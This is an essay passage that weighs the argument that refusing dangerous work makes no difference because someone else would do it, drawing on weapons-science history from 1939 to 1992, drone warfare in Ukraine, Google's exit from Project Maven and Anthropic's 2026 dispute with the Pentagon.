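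People in the survey overestimated how many others would choose the flight. On average, they guessed 53 per cent, but only 35 per cent did. The sentence about replacement raised their guess by nearly 4 percentage points. Telling people the real figure might make some of them more willing to take the train. Engineers who assume that all their colleagues are content to keep building could be making the same mistake, and an anonymous staff poll would be an easy way to find out.

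### Being right about making no difference

Most of the people who kept the money in the charity experiment could truthfully say that the children would have got nothing anyway. In every group that decided simultaneously, at least two people kept it, so no single refusal would have saved a donation. In the first round, 70 people together collected €700, and the charity lost €1,800. Someone who judges each choice by its separate effect will find that none of the 70 did any harm, whereas Parfit would say that they did harm together. More data of the same kind would not settle this disagreement.

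Self-interest did not seem to distort people's estimates much either. Falk and colleagues asked 87 outsiders, who could earn money only by guessing correctly, how likely seven group members were to all give. Their answers were about the same as those of the people who had to choose. This is mildly reassuring for an engineer who worries that she believes she is replaceable because she wants the job. But she may have more at stake than the subjects' €10, including her career and a large holding of shares.

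Other evidence suggests that people like to be less than fully responsible. Ziegler and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment in which almost a third of participants paid to make it less clear that a morally questionable result depended on them. Someone who only wanted to know what difference they made would have no reason to pay for this. An AI company can unintentionally provide the same comfort by dividing a project among so many teams that no one feels the outcome depends on them.

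Governments use the excuse too, and often add that their replacement would be worse. In 2016, when members of parliament proposed suspending British arms sales to Saudi Arabia, Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, replied that Britain would be "vacating a space that would rapidly be filled by other Western countries", and that these countries would have fewer scruples. George's older chemist and defenders of Anthropic make the same claim. It may be true in any of these cases, but checking it would require looking at the particular rivals and what they were able to do.

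Even then, the person who uses the excuse may not accept it. Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer of Enron, went to prison for helping to hide the company's losses. He later said that if he had refused, Enron would have found another finance chief, but that this did not excuse what he had done.

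## Weapons scientists and states that stayed or left, 1939 to 1992

Governments have often built a weapon because they feared that a rival was building one, and historians can now check some of those fears against the rivals' records. In the twentieth century, scientists and officials tried to stop, or refused to join, American work on atomic bombs, hydrogen bombs, biological weapons and a shield against nuclear missiles. The results are some of the best evidence on whether fear of a rival is a good guide, and whether it helps to leave without others.

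### The German bomb

In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had largely written. It warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. In *Thoughts on Making the Bomb*, Lamperti (2012) notes that Einstein set aside a lifetime's pacifism to urge the first steps towards an American bomb. Lamperti knows of no well-informed Western physicist who thought this was a mistake at the time.

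The fear was sincere but had little evidence behind it. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the first American ones were due. Compton had seen no intelligence about German work and assumed that German physicists were as capable as his colleagues. His warning also supported the faster American programme that he wanted. Around the same time, the Germans decided that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare during the war, and kept their research small.

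The Allies discovered this gradually. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German work was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while there were definite reasons to question it. In November, Allied investigators captured documents in Strasbourg that their scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, later called irrefutable evidence that Germany had no atomic weapons, according to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. The United States first tested a bomb in July 1945, eight months after the capture of these documents.

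Groves had reason to be cautious, since a single German bomb could have devastated London. But he wanted proof that Germany had no bomb, and he could hardly get that before Germany surrendered. By his standard, the defensive reason for the project would last as long as the war in Europe.

American experts later made the opposite mistake. The historian Houghton writes that they did not expect a Soviet atomic bomb before 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. So fear of a rival is not always exaggerated, but both times people who had to decide quickly misjudged the rival's progress by years.

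### Who left Los Alamos, and who stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, in early 1944. He thought the Allies needed a bomb only to deter Germany from using one. *Joseph Rotblat*, a study of his life, quotes him as saying that he doubted this reason from the beginning but kept working in case the Germans found a shortcut. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay he published in 1985, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. When Rotblat learned late that year that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

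Fear of Germany had also been the main motive for many of Rotblat's colleagues, and he asked some of them why they stayed. Most often they said they were curious whether their calculations were right, and would wait until after the test to join the debate about using the bomb. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and planned to oppose any further use once there was peace. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat counted all these people as the minority with a social conscience. He thought most of the scientists were content to let others decide what to do with their work.

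When the defensive reason for building the bomb disappeared, other reasons took its place, and several of them let people put off the moral question until the bomb existed. Robert Wilson, who led the experimental physics division, had also joined out of fear of a German bomb. Lamperti writes that Wilson helped organise meetings about what the bomb would mean for the world. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, argued there that people had to see the weapon's power before they would find ways to control it. Wilson let himself be persuaded. He later regretted staying after Germany's defeat and couldn't understand why he had, except that stopping "was not in the air".

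Wilson also believed that nobody had left. Security officers had made Rotblat promise to hide his reason for leaving and say he was worried about his wife in Poland. Because his colleagues never learned the real reason, his departure could not start one of Glover's spirals, in which one refusal encourages others, and it is only weak evidence that setting an example doesn't work.

Rotblat's departure did not noticeably delay the bomb, and in August 1945 the United States used it against Japan, which had no such weapon. The scientists who stayed and petitioned against bombing Japanese cities did no better. Physics Today recounts that the government ignored them. Rotblat probably achieved more afterwards. He moved into medical physics and helped found the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, and he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with them.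 Even so, he wrote in 1985 that he couldn't guarantee he would act differently if the same situation arose.

Isidor Rabi never joined Los Alamos full-time. Oppenheimer offered to make him associate director, but Rabi was helping to run a radar laboratory and thought the Allies could lose the war without enough radar. He also had family reasons for refusing, and he disliked bombing because it kills the just and the unjust alike. Radar helped the Allies find enemy aircraft and submarines, so he was right that a less dangerous technology would do more for their defence. But it also helped Allied bombers attack German cities.

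The scientists' reason for building the bomb was never quite the same as their employer's. Early in 1945, Goudsmit told a major on Groves's staff that it was wonderful that the Americans would not need to use their bomb. The major replied that if the Americans had such a weapon, they would use it. An engineer who joins an AI company to defend people against a foreign rival should likewise find out what the company would do if that rival turned out to be far behind.

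### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet test of 1949, some American scientists and officials wanted an all-out effort to build the "Super", a hydrogen bomb 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as the atomic bombs of the time. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear programme, consulted its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer. None of the eight members who met that October supported the effort (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

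In the same report they called for more nuclear material and for atomic weapons that troops could use on the battlefield, so they were not asking the country to disarm. They argued that the Super was unnecessary because the United States could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb with its large stock of atomic ones. They also thought that building it would not deter the Soviet Union from doing the same. Because its power had no limit, six members feared it might become "a weapon of genocide".

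These six wanted the United States to promise unconditionally never to build the Super. They hoped the example would help limit how destructive war could become. The other two, Rabi and Enrico Fermi, wanted the President to say that starting such a programme would be wrong and to invite other nations to join a solemn pledge. The main report describes a minority that would have made the American promise depend on the Soviet answer.

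Fermi and Rabi thought the pledge could work without inspectors because other countries would very probably detect a test. The committee had explained that only a test explosion could confirm that a design worked. A government that cheated would therefore have to risk discovery or rely on a weapon it had never tried. Nothing comparable would expose a secret AI project, since a developer can test a model inside its own building.

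President Truman overruled the committee and announced on 31 January 1950 that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. According to a State Department official's later account, Truman asked his advisers whether the Russians could build one, and when they said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice. This is the shortest form of the argument from defence, which goes straight from the first premise, that others will build the weapon, to the conclusion.

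The first premise was largely true. Soviet physicists were already studying hydrogen bombs before Truman decided. In August 1953 they tested a bomb that drew part of its power from fusion, and in November 1955 a full hydrogen bomb. The six had been too hopeful when they wrote that it was "by no means certain" the Russians would have one within a decade. Andrei Sakharov, one of the bomb's Soviet designers, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness and carried on.

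Truman may still have been wrong. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed one of the American weapons laboratories, reviewed the decision after the report became public and judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's advice was basically correct. The record of tests supports him. In November 1952, two weeks after its first hydrogen explosion, the United States tested an ordinary atomic bomb with a force of about 500 kilotons. The Soviet bomb of August 1953 reached about 400. Until 1955, then, the United States could have matched any bomb the Soviet Union had without building a hydrogen bomb, while keeping up enough research to follow quickly if the Soviet Union tested a larger one.

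That was possible because coming second was not a disaster. The United States exploded a hydrogen device three years before the first full Soviet bomb, but this lead did not give it control over the Soviet Union. People who expect superintelligence to bring a decisive strategic advantage will say that a lead in AI would be different. If they are right, York's judgement doesn't apply to AI; otherwise, they may be repeating Truman's mistake.

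Nobody tried the pledge, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. If Sakharov was right about Stalin, it would probably have failed at first. But Stalin died in March 1953, before any Soviet test of this kind, so a standing offer could have reached his successors before the first one.

In 1954 the government refused to restore the security clearance of Oppenheimer, one of the dissenting advisers. Lamperti thinks Oppenheimer's lack of enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb may have been the most important charge against him. Fermi, another of the dissenters, had called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing", but he went back to Los Alamos for a time and helped with the calculations.

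### Biological weapons and the treaty that failed to stop them

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do so. It would keep only defensive research, such as work on vaccines. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), testimony by the co-author of a history of that programme, describes what followed. The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. Britain, which had also given up its programme, proposed a treaty. The Soviet Union opposed it at first but dropped its opposition in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention, which banned states from developing, producing or keeping such weapons, was ready for signature in April 1972.

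On one reading, Nixon's decision is the best example of a unilateral exit leading to a joint one. A government that had already destroyed its own weapons could ask others to do the same without hypocrisy, and the Soviet Union agreed within three years. But the order of events doesn't prove that Nixon's decision caused the Soviet change of mind. The final text left out the British draft's ban on research and its right to inspect suspected sites, which would have made the treaty easy to sign for a government that meant to cheat.

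The Soviet government did cheat on an enormous scale. Leitenberg reports that at the end of 1971 the Central Committee of the Communist Party approved a large expansion of the country's biological weapons programme. The programme eventually had 40 to 50 sites, many of them under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Several factories stood ready to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year if the government expected a major war.

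Western governments got proof of the Soviet germ weapons programme in October 1989, when the director of one of its main laboratories defected to Britain. American and British leaders and officials then raised the programme with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as 15 times. Politburo documents show that Gorbachev knew about it, but he repeatedly denied that it existed. Russia did not admit to it until 1992. The Independent's *Russia broke germ weapons ban* quotes a deputy foreign minister as saying that banned activities had gone on from 1946 until March 1992. This account was probably incomplete. Leitenberg dates the programme to 1928, and the American and British governments said it was still running in September 1992.

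Both readings are therefore partly right, but judging Nixon's decision requires asking what would have happened without it. The Soviet programme began when no other country had one and expanded after the United States had stopped, so it doesn't look like a response to what the Americans were doing at the time. Keeping the American weapons would probably not have ended the Soviet programme.

The FBI and the US Army had been feeding false information to Soviet intelligence through a double agent. After Nixon's announcement, this included the claim that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. The White House and the CIA did not find out until early 1971. Leitenberg calls the deception incomprehensibly foolish but thinks it made no difference to the Soviet decision. The Central Committee documents he has seen never mention it, and Soviet spies never found a place where such work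 could be going on. Still, if any Soviet officials believed they were only keeping up with the United States, American agencies had given them evidence for it. A state that leaves a race unilaterally needs to make sure that all its agencies know it has left.

The United States lost little by giving up its germ weapons, because it could deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union's biological delivery systems could reach no American territory except Alaska. The people in most danger lived in Western Europe and China. They had no say in Nixon's decision, though it is hard to see how American germ weapons would have protected them.

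The decision may also have done some good. Leitenberg finds that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something already visible in the American programme before 1969. Soviet scientists had learned from two books by a leading figure in the wartime American programme, and apparently from carelessly published reports on American bomblets. The United States had helped to teach its rival by taking part in the race, and once it stopped, it had fewer new ideas of this kind to leak.

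The treaty also had some value, even though the Soviet Union broke it. It gave American and British leaders grounds to demand that the programme stop. Western aid later helped convert the Biopreparat sites to civilian work, and foreigners could visit them. But talks about access to the military laboratories collapsed in 1996, and the three main ones were still closed to foreigners when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

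An AI agreement could fail in the same way if it relied on promises alone. Large data centres are easier to find than laboratories growing bacteria, but a state could hide research on better training methods inside an ordinary company, much as the Soviet Union hid weapons work inside Biopreparat. Safe ways for insiders to report such research would then matter a great deal.

### Refusing to build a shield

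In 1983 President Reagan proposed a system to destroy nuclear missiles in flight. The research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, soon became known as "Star Wars". Its supporters could argue directly that it was defensive. About 90 scientists, including a former director of Los Alamos, joined a group which held that protecting people from nuclear attack made "good common and good moral sense", as Physics Today's *APS groups discuss SDI impact on physics* reports.

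Opponents answered that the shield would not work and that building it would be dangerous. Kogut, an organiser of the opposition, argued in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* that weapons in space would threaten a first strike and invite one. A country with even a partial shield might hope to attack first and stop the few missiles its enemy had left, so the enemy would have a reason to strike before the shield was ready. Kogut also cited a survey in which 98 per cent of members of the National Academy of Sciences in relevant fields thought the shield could not effectively protect the population against a determined Soviet attack.

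David Parnas, a computer scientist, came to share that view while working for the programme. In May 1985 its office put him on a panel about the computing it would need. He writes in *SDI* (Parnas, 1988) that the work paid $1,000 a day. He resigned on 28 June. With his letter he sent eight short essays explaining why nobody could trust the software, and he later published them in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel* called him the first scientist known to have stopped working for the programme in protest. Some thought he had given up too soon, since the panel's job was to find such problems and try to solve them.

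Parnas had advised the US Navy for years, and in *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987) he says that refusing to work on weapons may sometimes put the world in the hands of its worst enemies. He accepted that defence can justify building weapons, but only if the weapons would work as a defence. When he put this to other scientists who privately agreed that Reagan's missile shield was unrealistic, they often told him that the programme was good for their laboratories.

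Other scientists refused the programme's money as a group. From the summer of 1985, physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois collected signatures for a pledge neither to seek nor to accept such funding. By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* reports that the signers included 57 per cent of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments. The Scientist's *U.K. Petition Rejects SDI* reports that more than 500 British scientists made a similar promise.

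The programme's chief scientist said the pledge would have no effect, because most of the signers worked in fields it did not need. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but his office's figures lend him some support. It had received 3,000 unsolicited research proposals in the first months of 1986 and had money for only a tenth of them. Scientists could have withdrawn 2,700 proposals and the office could still have spent its whole budget, though perhaps on weaker research. The pledge never brought the programme close to running out of replacements, which is what happened in the invented company of 1,000 engineers.

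The petition was meant to deny the programme legitimacy as well as labour. An early version said that the programme depended crucially on individual scientists, but the text the American Physical Society reproduces says more about legitimacy. It argues that researchers who took the programme's money would lend it their universities' names just as its supporters were seeking votes in Congress. The programme's office had been advertising academics' enthusiasm, which became harder after 6,500 signatures. A scientist whose research others could do just as well may still be hard to replace as an endorser, and the same could be true of a well-known safety researcher at an AI company.

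Congress regularly gave the programme less than Reagan asked for, and the United States never built the shield he had described. The pledge may have contributed, but so did the cost, the technical problems and the end of the Cold War, and nobody can say how much each mattered. Researchers who would never have applied for the money gave up little by signing. For those who might have applied, signing raised a question of fairness to colleagues. Jack Ruina had deep doubts about the programme, but in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* he urged great caution about putting pressure on other researchers to refuse the money.

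### Famous weapons and commercial products

Four cases are too few to show how often leaving works, and they are not a fair sample. People remember Rotblat partly because he won a Nobel Prize. A chemist like Williams's George who quietly turned down a weapons job would leave almost no record, whether or not his refusal made a difference. Weapons that nobody built because enough people refused to work on them are also less likely to become famous. Well-known cases may therefore make refusal look less effective than it is.

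These were also state programmes, and stopping them was simpler in some ways than stopping AI. Nixon could end the whole American biological weapons programme with one decision, whereas four large American companies are building frontier models, each with its own investors and customers. The General Advisory Committee could point out that the hydrogen bomb had no known civilian use, so the public would lose only a weapon if the government gave it up. A government that stopped frontier AI would also delay medicines and other products that people want.

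The missile-defence scientists most closely resemble today's AI engineers, because research money gave them a personal reason to accept work they doubted. But a physicist who turned down a grant could usually keep her university post and apply for funding elsewhere, whereas an engineer who refuses to work on frontier models may lose her job, her unvested shares and her place in the field.

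## Drones as a comparison

If Ukraine had refused on principle to build armed drones, Russia would have built them anyway, and more Ukrainians would probably have died. But Ukraine's drones also give Russia a reason to build more, and armies and armed groups elsewhere copy whatever works for either side. The war is a hard case for the view that joining a dangerous race is always wrong. People who want to defend building powerful AI may be tempted to use it as a model, so it matters how closely the two cases resemble each other.

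### Millions of drones a year

The Russian and Ukrainian armies both rely heavily on FPV ("first-person view") drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers into a target by watching video from an onboard camera. Világgazdaság's *Rémületes hírt közölt Oroszország* (2026) reports a Russian deputy prime minister's claim that the country's manufacturers can make more than 15,000 a day, as many as they made in a month in 2023. That would be about 5.5 million a year. The Ukrainian defence ministry says Russia plans to make more than 7 million in 2026, according to Portal Obronny's *Bezzałogowy wyścig zbrojeń. Rosja planuje wyprodukować 7 mln dronów* (2026). A Ukrainian soldier and former member of parliament says in UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) that Ukraine plans to make 8 to 9 million.

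These figures all come from people on one side or the other of the war. Russia benefits from looking strong, and Ukraine gains aid by making the threat look large. The exact totals are doubtful, but both countries clearly make millions of drones.

Drones hit about 90 per cent of the Russian targets that Ukraine strikes, according to ministry figures reported in *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026* (Hodunova, 2026). This figure doesn't measure their share of casualties, because many of the targets are vehicles, command posts or other drones. In early 2025 a senior member of Ukraine's parliament said drones caused about 70 per cent of casualties on both sides. The ministry counted 302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by drones between January and 25 October (*302,000 Russian troops have been killed or wounded by Defense Forces drones*, 2026).

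The ministry's monthly figures also suggest how much extra effort a race like this can swallow.

| | January 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful drone strikes | 105,800 | 200,218 |
| Russian soldiers killed or wounded by drones | 29,572 | 27,072 |
| Killed or wounded per 100 strikes | 28 | 14 |

Strikes nearly doubled between January and June, but casualties fell slightly. Russian troops may have adapted. The soldier UA.News interviewed says assault groups, which could number in the dozens at the start of the invasion, now often have only a few men. Ukrainian pilots may also have aimed more often at supply routes and equipment. If adaptation is the main reason, Ukraine needed about twice as many strikes in June to do roughly the same harm as in January, and would have fallen behind if it had kept to January's number.

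### Using drones to stop drones

Each side keeps trying to counter the other's latest technique. Most FPV drones depend on a radio link, so armies jam the signal and pilots switch to other frequencies. In 2024 Russian units began to fly drones that trailed a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam. Ukraine copied them, and both sides hung nets over roads to stop drones. Engineers also wrote software that locks on to a target and steers the drone over the last few hundred metres if the link fails. Jamming has given both armies a reason to automate part of the pilot's job.

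Soldiers and engineers usually say a new technique works for between a few weeks and about three months before the other side can counter it. These are impressions rather than measurements, but they fit the rate at which Ukraine adopts new equipment. Its defence ministry approved 1,526 new models of weapons and other military equipment in the first eight months of 2026, or about six a day. Larger changes take longer to copy. Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for drones in 2024, and Russia did the same in November 2025.

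Drones are also one of the few affordable ways to stop drones. A Patriot missile can shoot down a long-range attack drone, but the missile costs several million dollars and the drone only tens of thousands. An interceptor drone that rams its target or explodes beside it can cost a few thousand. UA.News reports that the ministry recently approved one such model for use against Russian reconnaissance and strike drones. A country that refused to build any drones would therefore give up an important part of its air defence as well as a weapon.

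Ukraine's interceptor drones support the claim that a defender sometimes needs the same technology as the attacker, but they do not show that the defender needs the most advanced version. As far as is publicly known, they depend on pilots and small onboard programs, not frontier models. Amodei's claim that only comparably powerful AI could stop hostile drones is a forecast about future swarms.

### Is there a duty to use drones?

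In *Moral Predators* (2010), the philosopher Bradley Strawser argued that an army fighting for a just cause has a duty to use drones instead of crewed aircraft when drones would do the job as well. He reasoned that a commander should not expose soldiers to a deadly risk that achieves nothing. Few people would let a soldier defuse a bomb by hand if a robot could do it just as well.

Ukraine has extended this idea to the ground. Portal Obronny reports that in April President Zelensky announced that robots and drones had captured a Russian position without infantry and without Ukrainian losses. He said ground robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months, and that each mission had saved a life. That can't be right, since most soldiers sent on those missions would have survived. But if one in a hundred would have died, the robots still saved about 220 people.

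The duty Strawser describes applies only to a side with a just cause, and only if drones let its army fight as justly as it could without them. But a side with an unjust cause can use the same machines to spare its own soldiers. Strawser assumed that a person would still decide when to fire, and in 2015 he and two other philosophers argued against leaving that decision to machines.

An *autonomous weapon* selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who switches on such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. An FPV drone with a pilot in control is not an autonomous weapon, and some autonomous weapons use no AI.

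The computer scientist Stuart Russell has campaigned for years to ban autonomous weapons that attack people, and in 2023 he argued in *Nature* that the war in Ukraine made a ban more urgent. His main worry is scale. Today, an army needs people to fly its drones. Russia plans to expand its drone forces from 101,000 people to 165,500 by the end of 2026, and has cut pilots' training from three months to two. If drones needed no pilots, a handful of people could launch as many as they could afford. A government or a terrorist group could then carry out a massacre without persuading thousands of others to take part.

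Strawser and Russell can both be right, because sparing soldiers does not always require a weapon that chooses whom to kill. The Red Cross and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots want to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't adequately control, and to restrict the others. A defender that accepted these rules could still be allowed to use autonomous interceptors that attack only drones, but it would be at a disadvantage against an enemy that let its drones find and attack infantry after losing their radio links.

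### What Amodei says about autonomous weapons

In January Amodei described autonomous weapons as both a danger to democracies and a means of defending them. He imagined powerful AI controlling millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat any army and follow every citizen around. He also wrote that such weapons have legitimate uses, and that drones have been key to defending Ukraine and would probably be key to defending Taiwan.

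Amodei proposes using AI for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". Mass surveillance and propaganda at home clearly fail this test. He finds autonomous weapons harder to judge, and mainly fears that a few people could command a drone army without needing anyone else to obey them. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and such refusals have sometimes restrained governments. He therefore wants strong safeguards, possibly including oversight by other branches of government, and thinks some offensive uses of these weapons should count as crimes against humanity.

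Amodei gave a different reason when he refused a request from the Pentagon in February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence, but that today's frontier models are too unreliable to power them. Better models would weaken this objection but strengthen his fear about a drone army that a few people could command, because such an army would be more dangerous if it worked reliably.

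### Google leaves Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out people, vehicles and buildings in drone video. Google supplied some of the technology. In 2018 more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. That June Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out developing AI for weapons.

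The employees changed their company's policy, which one engineer could hardly have done alone, but they did not stop Maven. Only one company had refused, so the Pentagon had plenty of other contractors to choose from. Others took on the work, most prominently the data company Palantir, which in 2024 won a contract worth up to $480 million for its Maven software.

In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and a colleague wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead it. Google thus used the argument from defence to take up work it had once refused. That July, the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security (Albon 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*).

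The protest still had some value. It kept Google's policy in place for almost seven years, and it may have made other companies think harder about such contracts. But the employees had won only a promise, which management could withdraw without asking them.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic refused much less than Google had. According to its court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Department of Defense began using Claude in March 2025 under a special policy for government. That September, the department asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

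Talks broke down in February 2026. In his statement of 26 February, Amodei said Anthropic had offered to help make autonomous weapons more reliable, but the department had not accepted. He also promised to help the department switch smoothly to another supplier if it dropped Claude. He was not leaving the AI race, or even military work, and he expected another company to replace Anthropic.

The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a risk to the military's supply chain. A formal letter followed on 4 March. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. Even so, no American company had received this label before.

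The department argued that a private supplier should not decide how the military may lawfully use a tool it has bought, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. The argument has some merit, since voters can remove a government but not the head of an AI company. But the department could have protected its authority by buying from another supplier, and Anthropic accepted the department's right to do so.

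### What the rival suppliers did

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on 27 February, one day after Amodei's refusal. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company has the same two limits as Anthropic and a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI would run its models only in the cloud, keep its own safeguards in place and have its staff involved. It also said it had asked the government to offer every AI company the same terms and to settle with Anthropic.

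OpenAI's contract is narrower than the limit the company has stated. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The department's main policy on such weapons calls for appropriate human judgement but does not ban them. OpenAI replies that powering an autonomous weapon would require running a model on the weapon, which the contract doesn't allow. This offers some protection, but a model in a data centre could in principle choose targets and send them to drones by radio. Much therefore depends on OpenAI's own safeguards and its willingness to enforce them against a powerful customer.

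Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the Pentagon sought a tool with "minimal refusal rates". A lawsuit over public records revealed the request.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to put their systems on classified networks (Noury 2026, *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*). In September the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90 per cent of its classified work had moved from Anthropic to other suppliers. He added that the Maven work had moved months earlier (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Claude had reached the military largely through Maven, so the project that Google left had now replaced Anthropic too.

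It is unclear how good the replacements were. Pentagon staff and contractors told Reuters in the spring that they thought Claude was better than the alternatives and were reluctant to lose it. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT a lot better, but he was defending the department's decision to drop Claude.

Anthropic's refusal may also have made the next refusal less effective, because a Pentagon with seven suppliers depends less on any one of them. Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake. Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic* reports that clearing a new company for secret networks used to take 18 months or more, and that newer suppliers said it now took less than three months.

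On the other hand, several of the Pentagon's new suppliers said the military would not use their technology for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, the same two limits Anthropic had set before it lost its contracts, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. OpenAI repeated its ban in July and said it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI may have adopted these limits without Anthropic's example. But if all the suppliers hold to them, the Pentagon will find it harder to get around a refusal than it did when Google left Maven.

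### How the dispute stands

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two different laws against it. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for the company. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she found officials wanted "to make a public example" of Anthropic for criticising the government. She also pointed out that Hegseth had proposed forcing Anthropic to supply its technology only days before he called it a security risk.

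On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". So the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government.

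Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Michael said on television that day that the company was still "definitely" a risk (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

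Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, a figure no court has confirmed. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that it still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, the most any company had raised in a share listing. A company with so many other customers can afford to refuse the Pentagon. A smaller supplier that depends on military contracts might not survive being excluded, and if the September ruling stands, such a supplier will have reason to keep quiet about its moral objections.

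### States that went back to landmines

A state can also reverse its own restraint. The Ottawa treaty of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines, which go off when someone steps on or near them and can kill civilians decades after a war. Russia, China and the United States never joined. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all near Russia, left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states had recommended leaving together, citing a growing military threat to countries bordering Russia and Belarus.

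Their reasoning was a version of the argument from defence. Russia used mines heavily in Ukraine, and a small country with a long border may need them to slow an invasion. But the mines would be in the defenders' own soil, where their farmers and children might set them off. Norway also borders Russia and stayed in the treaty, so the threat alone did not require leaving. Each government had to decide how much mines would add to its other defences.

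The withdrawals show a weakness in agreements that leave out the most feared rival. For more than 20 years, most states did without these mines even though Russia kept them. The neighbours of Russia that withdrew had accepted this while they felt fairly safe, and left when they felt threatened. An AI agreement without China, or without the United States, would come under the same strain whenever the absent country seemed to pull ahead.

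The treaty's drafters foresaw part of this problem. A member must give six months' notice before it leaves, and if it is at war when the six months end, it must stay until the war is over. Ukraine tried to get around this in 2025 by announcing that it was suspending the treaty, though many lawyers and other members deny that it can. An AI agreement would need rules about leaving too. Members could not rely on each other if they could leave at once, but if they could never leave, a government that feared attack might refuse to join or break the rules.

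### The talks on autonomous weapons

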